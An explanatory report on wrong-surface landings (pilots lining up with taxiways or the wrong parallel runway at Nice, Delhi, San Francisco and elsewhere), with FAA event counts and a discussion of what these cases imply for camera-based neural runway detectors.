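# Taxiways, Highways and Parallel Runways Mistaken for the Landing Runway: Human Wrong-Surface Landings and What They Imply for Learned Runway Detectors

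## Runways, taxiways and the ways to tell them apart

In early June 2026 a private jet apparently landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at Leonard Thompson International Airport in Marsh Harbour, in the Bahamas. According to The Tribune's *AAIA probes private jet taxiway landing in Abaco* (2026), a smaller aeroplane already on the taxiway reportedly had to go onto the grass to avoid the jet, and no injuries were reported. A runway is the strip on which aircraft take off and land. A taxiway is a paved route on which they roll between the runway and the parking area. Many airports have a parallel taxiway, which runs alongside the runway in the same direction.

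A landing like this is a wrong-surface event, in which an aircraft lands on, takes off from, or lines up with a runway, taxiway or airport other than the one it has clearance for. The cleared runway is the one air traffic control has authorised the aircraft to use. *Wrong-Surface Events*, a reference article, quotes a similar definition from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That definition includes attempts, so an approach to the wrong surface counts even if the crew abandons the landing at the last moment.

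A confuser is anything in the scene that looks enough like the intended runway to be mistaken for it, such as a parallel taxiway. An FAA safety notice mentions several more: parallel runways, especially where they differ in size or surface colour; offset parallel runways, whose near ends are not level with each other; and neighbouring airports with similar layouts. Engineers are now developing camera systems that use a neural network to find the runway, and these must work from much the same view as the pilot's.

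### Paint and pavement by day

Under the US standard, which the FAA's *Airport Marking Aids and Signs* explains for pilots, runway markings are white and taxiway markings are yellow. A runway centreline is a row of stripes with gaps between them, while a taxiway centreline is a continuous line 15 to 30 centimetres wide.

The part of a runway available for landing starts at the threshold. Most larger runways have a block of long white stripes there, side by side like piano keys. In one version of the marking, the number of stripes depends on the runway's width, with 4 stripes for 60 feet (18 metres), 12 for 150 feet (45 metres) and 16 for 200 feet (60 metres). If the threshold is further along than the start of the pavement, a white bar ten feet wide crosses the runway at the threshold. The runway's number comes after the stripes. About 1,000 feet (300 metres) past the threshold, two broad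 white rectangles mark where a landing pilot aims.

Taxiways have none of these markings. They are also usually narrower, but a pilot in the air can judge width only by comparing it with something else in view.

Not every runway has the full set of markings. One that serves only visual approaches may have just a number and a dashed centreline. The FAA standard calls for threshold stripes on such a runway only if international airliners use it, and for aiming rectangles only if jets use it and it is at least 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) long. Colour is not always a reliable guide either, because vehicle roads inside an airport can have solid white edges and a dashed white line between the lanes, much like a runway. A closed runway normally has a yellow cross at each end, but the FAA warns that a temporarily closed one may have no visual sign of the closure.

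Most of this paint is hard to make out from far away. US runway numerals are 60 feet (18 metres) long, but a pilot on the usual 3-degree descent sees them at a very shallow angle. A person with normal eyesight can read a character about a twelfth of a degree tall. As a rough estimate, the number therefore becomes legible somewhat less than a kilometre away, some 12 seconds before an airliner passes over it. Haze, glare or worn paint would shorten the distance.

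### Lights by night

After dark the pilot has to go by lights. The main differences, from the FAA's *Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids*, are these:

| Lights | Runway | Taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | White; yellow near the far end of instrument runways | Blue |
| Centreline, where present | White, then red and white, then red toward the far end | Green |
| Near end, as an arriving pilot sees it | A green row across the threshold | None |
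| Far end | A red row across the pavement | None |
| Ahead of the pavement | Approach lights on some runways | None |

Green lights appear on both runways and taxiways. They form a row across the near end of a runway but run along the middle of a taxiway.

Approach lights extend 2,400 to 3,000 feet (730 to 910 metres) in front of the threshold on runways with precision instrument guidance, and about half as far on other instrument runways. Some include lights that flash in sequence, which the pilot sees as a ball of light running toward the runway twice a second. Many runways also have a pair of synchronised flashing lights, one on each side of the threshold, to help pilots pick out the runway among other lights.

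The precision approach path indicator (PAPI) is a row of two or four lights beside the runway that look red to a pilot who is too low and white to one who is too high. The FAA gives its visible range as about 5 miles by day and up to 20 miles at night. For an older system, the visual approach slope indicator (VASI), it gives 3 to 5 miles by day and 20 miles or more at night. Pilots can therefore often see a PAPI long before they can read the runway number.

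However, a PAPI is poor evidence that an aircraft is lined up correctly. Its safe area typically extends 10 degrees to either side of the runway's extended centreline, out to 3.4 nautical miles. At that distance, the area reaches about 1,100 metres to either side, which is wide enough to include the approach to a close parallel runway. The FAA tells pilots to line up with the runway first, then descend by the lights.

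Two runways at the same airport can also look very different at night. On 21 September 2025 at Nice, France, a Nouvelair Airbus A320 had clearance to land on the left runway, 04L, but lined up with the right one, 04R, where an easyJet A320 was waiting to take off. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the height reading in the Nouvelair aircraft fell to 10 feet (3 metres) as the aircraft passed over the other jet. About 20 seconds earlier, the controller had mentioned 04L again, and the crew had replied that they were on short final for 04L. They then abandoned the landing.

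The lights on both runways were at the lowest of four brightness settings. Runway 04L had its green threshold lights, flashing identification lights and PAPI on, while 04R had only its edge, centreline and runway end lights on. But 04R has had LED lamps since 2022, while 04L still has halogen bulbs, and the BEA describes the 04R lights as much brighter at night. The airport had also reduced the range of the 04L PAPI to 7 kilometres for environmental reasons. The crew therefore lined up with the brighter runway, although most of the lights that mark a landing runway were off there.

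It is still unclear whether the brightness misled them. BEA's *Investigation Update* (2026) reports that investigators re-enacted the flight at night and asked a state laboratory to study how pilots perceive the two sets of lights. The investigation was still under way in September 2026.

### Numbers and letters

A runway's number is the magnetic heading of an aircraft landing on it, rounded to the nearest ten degrees and without the final zero. The two runways at Nice point to 043 degrees, so both are 04. From the opposite direction, the same pavement is runway 22. Parallel runways share a number and are distinguished by a letter, L for left and R for right, with C for centre if there are three. Left and right depend on the direction of approach, so the runway that is 04L from one end is 22R from the other.

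A compass cannot distinguish parallel runways from each other or a runway from its parallel taxiway. The letter in a runway's name gives only its position among its neighbours. A pilot too far out to read the painted markings has to count strips, and the count is wrong if it includes a taxiway. The FAA (2022) describes a pilot who counted Taxiway A as runway 2L and therefore took runway 2L for runway 2R. The pilot expected to land on 2R, although the clearance was for 2L. Expectation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as what one expects to see, makes such a mistake harder to notice.

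### Approaches by eye and by instrument

On a visual approach, the crew flies by looking at the airport and may use instruments as a check. On an instrument approach, the crew follows radio or satellite guidance at least until they see the runway.

The standard radio aid is the instrument landing system (ILS), which sends two beams from the ground. One shows whether the aircraft is too high or too low. The other, the localizer, shows whether it is left or right of the runway centreline.

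Each ILS serves one runway. At Nice, the system for 04L transmits on 109.95 MHz and the one for 04R on 110.7 MHz. The localizer is a good defence against mistaking another surface for the landing runway because its signal does not depend on what the pavement looks like. The two centrelines at Nice are 309.5 metres apart, so a crew that had tuned the 04L localizer but lined up with 04R would see the needle well off centre in the last few kilometres. The check fails if the crew has not tuned the localizer, has tuned the wrong one or does not look at it, and it is unavailable on the many runways that have no ILS.

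Some approaches start on instruments and finish by eye. The Nouvelair crew followed satellite guidance toward the coast on a heading of about 360 degrees. With a runway in sight, the pilot then switched off the autopilot and turned right by hand to line up. A sidestep, which is a late change of landing runway from one parallel to another, is also flown by eye. If the crew leaves the first runway's localizer tuned, the needle is centred when the aircraft is lined up with that runway instead of the new one.

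### How a camera system finds a runway

Airliners can already land themselves, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) note in *LARD* that the existing method is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings per hour, so it is used only in bad weather. They see cameras as a possible addition, partly because airlines may one day fly with a single pilot, who cannot do everything during a landing.

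One design has three stages. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, which presents a public set of runway images, adopt it from the company Daedalean:

1. A learned detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a box around the runway in the camera picture.
2. The software crops the picture to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's four corners.
3. A geometric calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.

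The third stage relies on perspective. A strip of width *W* at distance *d* appears about *p* = *fW*/*d* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. In Bougacha and colleagues' sample scenario, the image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, so *f* is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide is then about 20 pixels across at 2 kilometres and less than 7 at 6 kilometres. Six kilometres is the greatest distance in their dataset, and they still consider runways recognisable there. If the runway's width is known, the formula also gives its distance from its width in pixels. The four corners of the runway provide eight measurements (two coordinates each), enough to solve for the six unknowns, three of position and three of angle.

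At a range as long as 6 kilometres, a one-pixel error in the width would change the distance estimate by roughly a kilometre if the system used width alone.

The calculation also needs the true dimensions of the strip. Suppose the first stage puts its box around a taxiway half as wide as the runway. At 1 kilometre the taxiway is 20 pixels across, and a calculation that assumes a 45-metre runway gives a distance of 2 kilometres. The length of the strip might reveal the mismatch, if the designers included a check for it.

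Painted markings help this camera even less than they help the pilot. At 1 kilometre, a runway numeral is about one pixel tall. A taxiway's yellow centreline is less than one pixel wide even at the dataset's closest distance, 280 metres before the threshold, so it can tint the pixels it crosses but will not appear as a sharp line. A camera with more pixels over the same field of view would resolve these markings proportionally better.

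The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps only boxes above some cut-off. Bougacha and colleagues use 0.5 in defining their measurements. In a picture with one runway, a parallel taxiway and a road, the detector might give the runway 0.92, the taxiway 0.61 and the road 0.30. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove the road box but keep the taxiway box, which is a false positive (a detection where there is no runway). Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would remove the taxiway box too. But if haze lowered the runway's score to 0.65 in the next picture, the higher cut-off would also remove the runway box, causing a missed detection. Evaluators decide whether a box is correct by comparing it with the labelled box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

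There is some evidence that networks confuse runways and taxiways. Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Runway vs. Taxiway*, trained a network to sort pictures into the two classes, starting with 250 of each. The network consistently misclassified pictures, although the researchers had assumed that the different markings would make the task fairly easy. They attributed the errors to similar textures in the surrounding pavement. A larger and more varied set of pictures improved the results, but very similar textures still caused errors, and they went on to crop the pictures to the markings. The network was a small classifier, not a landing system, but its pictures came from a dataset for detecting surface markings, where the paint is probably much easier to see than it is from several kilometres out.

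A box around the wrong runway still contains a runway, so an evaluator who checks only whether the detector found runways will count it as correct. Runway identification, which means deciding which runway is in the box, is a separate task that needs information such as the clearance, a map or the aircraft's position. The two runways at Nice have the same width and heading. If an aircraft were cleared to land on 04L and its camera system put the box around 04R, the later stages could work well and still guide the aircraft accurately to 04R.

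## How often aircraft line up with the wrong surface

In the United States, about five aircraft a week land on or approach the wrong surface, according to an FAA count quoted by the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a group with members from government and industry. From October 2016 to December 2022, the FAA recorded 1,641 of these events, plus 326 departures from the wrong surface, or about one departure a week. General aviation, which is roughly all civil flying except airline and charter flights, accounted for 83% of the landing events and 87% of the departures.

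The committee also analysed 2,786 reports, some mandatory and some voluntary. Approaches to the wrong runway were the most common type, followed in order by landings on the wrong runway, approaches to the wrong airport, landings at the wrong airport and landings on taxiways. GAJSC does not give a number for each type or explain why it had more reports than the 1,967 events in the FAA count. Several reports may describe one event, or the reports may cover a longer period.

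The study counts wrong-surface landings separately from wrong-surface approaches, so by definition none of the approaches ended in a wrong-surface landing. GAJSC nonetheless finds this reassuring.

Taxiway events may be less common, but they can be very dangerous because other aircraft wait on taxiways. On 10 August 2018, a chartered Gulfstream jet cleared for runway 35 at Philadelphia lined up with parallel taxiway E, where four small airliners were standing. The pilot abandoned the landing about 0.2 kilometres from the end of the taxiway. *Wrong Surface* (Beatty, 2018) cites a preliminary finding that the jet came within about 200 feet (60 metres) of the first airliner.

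### Earlier counts

Older FAA totals for fiscal years 2016 to 2018 (October 2015 to September 2018) differ. *Wrong-Surface Events* gives 557 approach and landing events. The business aviation association NBAA (2018) gives 596 in a report on an FAA safety summit held in August 2018, before the period had ended. AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings* also gives 596 but describes it as a two-year total. None of the three explains the differences.

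| Source | Period | Approach and landing events | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatty | Fiscal 2016 | 330 | 331 |
| *Wrong-Surface Events* | Fiscal 2016–2018 | 557 (186 a year) | 464 (155 a year) |
| NBAA | Fiscal 2016–2018, incomplete | 596 (about 200 a year) | Not given |
| GAJSC | October 2016–December 2022 | 1,641 (263 a year) | 326 (52 a year) |

The older series averages 155 departures a year and the newer one 52, mostly because the older series includes fiscal 2016, which had 331, and the newer one starts with fiscal 2017. For fiscal 2017 and 2018 combined, the older series has 133 departures, or about 67 a year. None of these sources explains why fiscal 2016 was so high. A fall of 80% from one year to the next looks more like a change in counting than in how pilots behaved, but that is a guess.

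The same subtraction makes the landing counts fit worse, leaving 227 events for fiscal 2017 and 2018, or about 114 a year. If the newer total is also right, the average from October 2018 to December 2022 was about 333 a year, nearly three times as high, even though the pandemic cut traffic. This apparent rise is weak evidence that pilots were making the mistake more often, because controllers and pilots may have reported more events after the near-collision of Air Canada flight 759 at San Francisco in July 2017, or the FAA may have added events to its records later.

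The FAA's *Arrival Alerts Page Safety Risk Management Document Without Hazards* (2021) gives an average of 417 wrong-surface events per fiscal year, including departures, while the GAJSC figures add up to about 315. The FAA document does not state which years it averaged, but it says the agency began tracking these events in 2016. If the average includes fiscal 2016, that year's 661 events would account for much of the difference.

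The sources agree better on the conditions in which these events happen. More than 85% of the events in *Wrong-Surface Events* happened in daylight. NBAA puts the share above 90% and says visibility was usually more than three miles (5 kilometres). It concludes that wrong-surface events are most likely in visual conditions, but the figures do not establish this, because most flying also takes place by day and in good weather. If 90% of landings were in daylight, for example, a 90% share of the events would mean that the risk was the same by day and by night.

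### Newer figures and other countries

The GAJSC total, which runs through December 2022, is the most recent of these national counts. The FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026* has no newer count, and one of its aims is to validate wrong-surface events "for better accuracy". The plan does include one figure that does not depend on filed reports. Software that warns controllers when an aircraft is heading for a taxiway detected more than 70 potential taxiway landings between 2018 and 2023. The software now runs at 43 large airports, but the FAA installed it gradually, so the figure does not give a reliable annual rate.

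More recent figures exist for runway incursions, a broader category, but they cannot be used as counts of wrong-surface events. NBAA's *Bizav Safety Experts Share Tips on Preventing Runway Incursions* (2025) reports 1,667 incursions in 2024 at US airports with control towers. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports a total about 1% lower for 2025, although the two most serious classes rose from nine events to about 13. The FAA definition, also used in *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026), covers any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly present on the protected area of a runway. It therefore includes a truck that crosses a runway without permission but seems to exclude a landing on a taxiway.

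The figures from outside the United States are older. *Wrong-Surface Events* cites 82 approaches and landings at the wrong airfield by European operators between 2007 and 2017, from a bulletin by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The bulletin's title refers to incorrect airport surfaces, so the 82 may include wrong runways as well as wrong airports. The article also cites a review by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines worldwide. IATA found 164 reports of airline crews lining up incorrectly, or one per 156,088 flights.

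### A rate per landing

Calculating a U.S. rate requires the number of landings. FAA controllers and contractors count landings and takeoffs together at airports with towers. The total was 51.8 million in 2018, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Aerospace Forecast*. The FAA reports 47.7 million for 2021, up 7.1% from the previous year, which implies about 44.5 million in 2020, the first pandemic year. The FAA's *Terminal Area Forecast Executive Summary* gives 52.6 million for 2022.

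An average of 50 million operations a year is therefore reasonable for the GAJSC period, and about half of them, 25 million, are landings. Dividing 263 events by 25 million landings gives roughly one event per 95,000 landings. The same method gives about one event per 480,000 takeoffs.

The rate of actual landings on the wrong surface must be lower, because the 263 events include approaches that the crew abandoned or corrected. Unreported events would raise the true rate. The result is still within the same order of magnitude as IATA's figure for airlines, although IATA used different reports and a different definition.

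General aviation has more than its share of the events. The 30 largest US airports, where most of the traffic is airline flights, handled 11.8 million of the 52.6 million landings and takeoffs in 2022, or 22%. Airlines also fly to hundreds of smaller airports, yet all flying outside general aviation accounted for only 17% of the landing events.

A rate this low is hard to test against. If a camera system made no wrong-surface errors in 10,000 independent test landings, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 (at 95% confidence), almost 30 times the rate estimated here for pilots. Showing through landings alone that the system does at least as well as pilots would require about 285,000 error-free landings.

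### Parallel runways and the more prominent one

About 75% of the events involve parallel runways, according to AVweb. An FAA safety notice also says that parallel and offset parallel runways lead to more wrong-surface landings than any other layout. As with daylight, we can't calculate the extra risk from this share without knowing how many landings take place at airports with parallel runways. But these runways are plausibly easier to confuse because they share a heading and often look alike.

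Offset parallels add a further difficulty. GAJSC warns that pilots are tempted to choose the "more visually dominant runway" even when their clearance is for the other one. Perspective can make a runway dominant without any difference in paint or lighting. For an aircraft at a given height, the area that a flat strip takes up in the view is proportional to

*W* (1/*a*² − 1/*b*²),

where *W* is the strip's width, *a* the distance to its near end and *b* the distance to its far end.

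Suppose two parallel runways are the same width and 2,500 metres long, but one starts 1,000 metres closer to the arriving aircraft. When the aircraft is 10 kilometres from the closer runway, that runway takes up about 30% more of the pilot's view than the other. At 3 kilometres, it takes up twice as much, or three times as much if it is 45 metres wide and the other is 30. If the closer runway is the wrong one, it becomes more conspicuous relative to the correct one during the approach, just when the pilot should be checking the choice. The closer runway also covers more pixels in a camera image.

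Non-parallel runways can cause a similar problem. AIN's *FAA Introduces More Airport Arrival Alert Notices* (2024) reports more alignment errors at airports with close offset parallels and at airports where intersecting runways start near each other. Arrival Alert Notices show pilots a picture of the confusing view before they fly. The first eleven airports on the FAA's list included Lincoln in Nebraska, Tucson in Arizona and Reid-Hillview in San Jose, California. According to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in international flight operations, a second batch in January 2024 brought the total to 41 airports.

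Layout is only part of the explanation. GAJSC found pilot error was the leading factor, mainly failures to cross-check, follow procedures, plan and communicate. It also lists late clearance changes by controllers. According to the FAA's 2021 document, the pilot had read the clearance back correctly in most cases. The FAA notice describes pilots who repeat the assigned runway correctly and then fly to the one they usually use. A correct readback is therefore little assurance that the pilot is looking at the right runway.

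### A wrong-parallel landing at Delhi

On 23 November 2025, an Ariana Afghan Airlines Airbus A310 landed on runway 29R at Delhi although it had been cleared for 29L. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A310 registered YA-FGF* confirms the event, based on the Indian authorities' notification. AeroInside's *Ariana Afghan A313 at Delhi on Nov 23rd 2025* (2026) summarises the preliminary report that Indian investigators released on 9 January 2026.

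At 18 nautical miles (33 kilometres) out, the crew reported that they were following the localizer for 29L. They later correctly read back the instruction to continue to 29L. The controller cleared them to land when they were 2 nautical miles from touchdown, while an Air India flight was departing from 29R. The A310 landed on 29R.

The crew later said that they had lost the ILS 4 nautical miles from touchdown and could not tell the two runways apart in poor visibility. It was about noon and hazy. The last weather report before the landing gave a general visibility of 1,200 metres, with 2,000 metres for runway 29L and 1,500 for 29R. An airliner typically flies the last 4 nautical miles in about 100 seconds, and would have been within 2,000 metres of the runway for only the last 28. If the crew's account is right, they may have flown for more than a minute without the ILS and without seeing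 a runway.

Other aircraft landed on 29L without trouble before and after, which makes a fault in the ground transmitter less likely. India's aviation regulator said it was unclear whether the aircraft's own ILS equipment had failed. Investigators have the flight data, but the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the landing.

Delhi's runway 29R was in use only for departures, so its approach lights, ILS and descent-angle lights were off. Two months earlier at Nice, the Nouvelair crew had also lined up with a departure runway that lacked the usual landing lights. The missing lights were evidence of the mistake in both cases, but they did not prevent it. The Delhi event is less typical in other respects, since most wrong-surface events happen in good visibility and involve general aviation.

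### Events missing from the counts

The US figures depend largely on controllers, who work only at airports with towers. The FAA's forecast covers 524 airports with towers and more than 2,000 without. Where there is no tower, no controller assigns a runway or watches the approach, so a mistake may go unrecorded unless a pilot or witness reports it. Even where there is a tower, a pilot who notices the error several kilometres out and switches to the correct runway may leave no record.

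The apparent taxiway landing at Marsh Harbour in June 2026 came to light partly because, according to The Tribune, workers repairing radar equipment reportedly saw the jet land. The newspaper also quotes a local aviation official as saying that many airports in the outer islands of the Bahamas have no air traffic control.

The detailed accounts have a different bias, toward airline flights, because investigators devote most effort to events that could have killed many people and airliners' recorders preserve much of what happened. Air Canada 759, the best-known case, was an airline flight that nearly landed on an occupied taxiway at night, while the typical event in the FAA's counts is a general aviation flight that approaches the wrong runway in daylight.

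## Air Canada 759 at San Francisco, 2017

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board nearly landed on taxiway C at San Francisco International Airport, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 had clearance to land on the parallel runway, 28R. AVweb's *NTSB Finds Lessons In Near-Disaster At SFO* puts the number of people at risk at about 1,100. The incident was the first without injuries or damage on which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had produced a major report.

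The cockpit voice recorder overwrote its recording of the incident before senior Air Canada officials realised how serious it was. The main evidence of what the pilots saw and thought is therefore their later accounts, in the NTSB's *Flight Crew Interview Summaries* (2018).

### The last minute

On a clear night, the crew flew the FMS Bridge Visual approach, in which the autopilot follows a stored route that meets the runway at an angle and the pilot flies the last part by eye. About 4 miles out, the captain switched off the autopilot, as the airline's procedures required, and turned toward what he took for runway 28R.

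The first officer was supposed to monitor the approach, but he was looking down to set the altitude and heading for a possible go-around (an abandoned landing followed by a climb) and had trouble finding the runway heading on his chart. When he looked up, the aircraft was already lined up with the taxiway.

The times and heights below come from Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A320-211 C-FKCK, Friday 7 July 2017* and the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the NTSB's full report.

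| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:55:46 | 300 ft (90 m) | The crew mentions lights across the runway and asks the tower to confirm the landing clearance |
| 23:55:52 | | The flight disappears from the controller's surface display |
| 23:55:56 | | The controller replies that nobody else is on 28R |
| About 23:56:00 | 150 ft (45 m) | The captain of the first waiting airliner asks on the radio, "Where is that guy going?" |
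| 23:56:03 | 100 ft (30 m) | The A320 passes over that airliner, whose captain tells the tower it is on the taxiway |
| 23:56:05 | About 85 ft (26 m) | The A320's crew adds power |
| About 23:56:07 | 59 ft (18 m) | The A320 reaches its lowest point, over the second airliner |
| 23:56:10 | Climbing | The controller orders a go-around |

The Flight Safety Foundation puts the controller's reply four seconds earlier. In both accounts, about 20 seconds passed between the crew's question and the go-around. The crew asked late because the frequency was busy.

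The controller's answer was correct for runway 28R, but the crew had asked about the pavement ahead of them, which was the taxiway. The first officer later said the answer had falsely reassured him.

One controller was working every position in the tower while a second was on a break. The A320 was so far right of its proper course that it disappeared from his display for 12 seconds, which was most of the time in which a warning could have helped. The system also did not sound an alarm, because it was not designed to predict a landing on a taxiway.

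As the A320 approached, the crew of the second waiting airliner, a Philippine Airlines Airbus A340, switched on their lights, lighting up part of the taxiway and the aircraft ahead. The A320 passed over the third airliner at 200 feet (60 metres) and the fourth at 250 feet (75 metres). It landed normally on 28R on its second approach.

Published figures for the closest gap vary widely. KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO* (2018) gives the investigators' estimate, 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 metres), and notes that earlier estimates were "within 100 feet". The figure in the headline of AVweb's *Air Canada Flight Misses By Four Feet* is probably the A320's lowest height, 59 feet, minus the height of the A340 below it, about 55 feet. That assumes the A320 was at its lowest exactly above the A340's tail. It also assumes that the A320's radio altimeter was accurate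 with another aircraft underneath, which AVweb noted was uncertain.

### One missing row of lights

Runways 28L and 28R are 750 feet (230 metres) apart, and taxiway C is less than 500 feet (150 metres) to the right of 28R. The airport had closed 28L for construction that night and switched off the runway's lights.

| Surface, left to right | Appearance that night | What the captain took it for |
|---|---|---|
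| Runway 28L | Dark, with a flashing X at the threshold | He did not notice it |
| Runway 28R | Runway lights, approach lights and descent-angle lights | 28L |
| Taxiway C | Green centreline lights and the lights of waiting aircraft | 28R |

A pilot might find 28R by looking for the second lit strip from the left. This works on an ordinary night, when the lit strips are 28L, 28R and taxiway C. With 28L dark, the pilot would take 28R for 28L and taxiway C for 28R, even though 28R itself looks the same as usual. The pilot in the FAA's example who counted Taxiway A as a runway miscounted in a similar way. Software that identified runways by counting from the left could make the same mistake.

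The captain had flown to San Francisco many times and could not recall ever seeing 28L dark. The first officer had landed on 28R two nights earlier, about 18 minutes before 28L closed. So both pilots had reason to expect two lit runways and to aim for the right-hand one.

The construction lights resembled the floodlights over an aircraft parking area and could have made the closed runway, 28L, look like part of one. But the captain remembered the left side of the airport as completely dark, so the lights probably did not mislead him directly.

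The best evidence that the scene was confusing comes from the crew of a Delta Boeing 737 that had landed on 28R four minutes earlier. The pilots told investigators that the lights on taxiway C gave the impression of a possible runway. According to BloombergQuint's *Runway Lights Baffled Pilots on Night of San Francisco Near-Miss* (2018), both pilots checked their instruments to make sure they were lined up correctly. About 40 minutes after the near-collision, the Delta first officer phoned the tower to suggest that crews use the ILS for 28R or that the tower turn on the lights of 28L. The captain of the Air Canada flight later also recommended leaving a closed runway's lights on. This would restore the usual pattern of lights but make it easier for someone to land on the closed runway by mistake.

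### Why the other cues failed

Several features of the scene could have shown the crew that they were approaching a taxiway:

- The flashing X on 28L was 20.5 feet (6.2 metres) wide. By the same rough estimate as for painted runway numbers, it would have become recognisable about 4.3 kilometres away, after the captain had chosen his strip. By then it was also some 5 degrees to the left of where he was heading. The NTSB found that the marker was not designed to attract crews approaching a different runway. Neither pilot saw it.
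- Runway 28R had approach lights and taxiway C had none. The captain saw them but attributed them to 28L, which would normally have had them too. He noticed that his own "28R" looked dimmer and lacked descent-angle lights, but he kept going while he tried to find out why.
- Taxiway C had green centreline lights. The first officer saw many green lights but remembered some of them as a line across the pavement, as at a runway threshold. The captain said that he did not see all of them because something obscured his view.
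- Blue edge lights may have been of little help here. In the NTSB update that ISHN's *Something did not look right to pilots in near miss* reproduces, the blue lights are on the short taxiways that link C to the runway, and only green lights run along C itself. The first officer recalled no blue lights.
- The taxiway also had flashing yellow guard lights. Neither pilot described seeing them in the interviews, although the captain remembered flashing green lights.
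- The taxiway is 75 feet (23 metres) wide and the runway 200 feet (61 metres). A strip that narrow looks like the runway seen from 2.7 times as far away. The first officer suggested that this was why both pilots thought they had begun the go-around at about 400 feet, when they were really at about 85. The difference in width could explain only part of that error.
- The waiting aircraft should have been the clearest sign. However, their lights formed a straight line, which the NTSB considered consistent with the outline of a runway. Neither pilot recalled seeing any aircraft on the first approach, only lights.

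The first officer did not provide an independent check either. When he finally looked up, he briefly wondered whether he was looking at a taxiway. He dismissed the idea because he trusted the captain not to have lined up with one, which is an example of expectation bias.

The NTSB concluded that one or more conspicuous cues near the seawall, just before the pavement, probably prompted the captain to go around. The first officer reportedly called for a go-around at the same moment. He later said he was unsure whether he had recognised the taxiway or just thought something looked wrong.

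### The notice, the ILS and fatigue

The dark runway explains why the crew chose a strip one place too far to the right, but not why they were unaware of the closure or did not use their instruments to correct the mistake.

The closure of runway 28L appeared in the flight papers and in the airport information that the crew received before descending. The captain saw the notice before departure. In his first interview, he said that the lights he took for 28L had seemed "strange" because he recalled that the runway was due to close, but he then assumed it was open. The NTSB, in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759*, concluded that he did not recall the information when he needed it. If his account is right, he remembered the closure but trusted what he thought he could see. The interview took place a week after the event, so it is not enough to establish which account is correct.

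In a later interview he said the crew had given the closure little emphasis because they expected to arrive before it. He blamed their late arrival on the flight leaving 35 minutes late. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even 35 minutes earlier the flight would have arrived at about 23:21, after the scheduled closing time of 23:00. Thunderstorms on the way and detours ordered by controllers may explain the rest of the delay.

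The first officer also forgot to enter the ILS frequency for 28R, and the captain did not notice. This was the only approach in Air Canada's A320 database that required manual tuning, and the instruction was easy to miss on the chart. If he had entered the frequency, the localizer needle would have been at or near its left limit as the aircraft approached taxiway C, because the needle normally reaches the end of its scale about 350 feet (107 metres) from the centreline at the threshold. The cockpit map was no substitute, because the captain considered it inaccurate and had zoomed it out too far to see the line extending from the runway.

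Both pilots were tired. It was almost 3 a.m. in Toronto, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. The NTSB found that fatigue probably contributed to the initial mistake, the failure to question it and the late go-around. The captain's schedule complied with Canadian rules but would have broken US ones.

Correct localizer guidance would probably have prevented the near-collision, even with a tired crew and a dark runway. The Delta flight's successful landing supports this, but one landing is not enough to establish how often an instrument check would work.

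### Findings, changes and criticism

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the crew mistook taxiway C for the landing runway because they had not reviewed the closure notice effectively. It listed the untuned ILS, expectation bias, fatigue, poor crew coordination and the way Air Canada presented the approach procedure and notices as contributing factors.

The board ruled out airport lighting as a factor because it met US regulations. Air Canada disagreed and listed the airport's runway and construction lighting among the contributing causes in its submission. ABC7 News' *Air Canada issues new report on dramatic near miss at SFO* quotes a retired captain who considered any party's submission defensive. But lighting can meet regulations and still contribute to a mistake, and the NTSB's own findings partly support the airline. They include the pilots' expectation of seeing two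 runways, and the board recommended research into making closed runways more conspicuous at night.

The NTSB made five other recommendations to the FAA. It asked for cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are lined up with a surface that is not a runway, and later also when they are lined up with the wrong runway. It also asked for tower systems that detect potential taxiway landings. It had made a similar recommendation in March 2011 and closed it that September as "Unacceptable Action". Of the remaining two, one concerned approaches that need unusual manual tuning and the other concerned how notices to pilots are presented. In a seventh recommendation, the NTSB asked Canada's transport department to revise its fatigue rules for reserve pilots called in to fly at night.

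The FAA had already acted in August 2017, when it stopped allowing visual approaches to San Francisco at night if an adjacent parallel runway is closed and required crews to use the ILS or satellite guidance instead. It also required two controllers in the tower until the late-night rush ended.

A former NTSB investigator argued in Aviation Week's *When A Near-Accident Requires Deeper Investigation* that the board had avoided examining its own role. The board faulted Air Canada for reporting the event late, but its rules required notification only if an aircraft landed on or took off from a taxiway, or avoided a collision after a runway incursion. The former investigator also objected that the board had given little weight to an earlier taxiway landing at Seattle-Tacoma. The reporting rule is a substantial problem for anyone studying these events, because investigators may have no voice recording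 when a crew goes around in time.

### Philadelphia, 2018

Thirteen months later, the crew of the chartered Gulfstream at Philadelphia lined up with taxiway E instead of runway 35. No closed parallel runway complicated that approach. BloombergQuint's *Charter Jet Almost Hit Four Planes While Landing in Philadelphia* counts the event among at least four similar cases since San Francisco.

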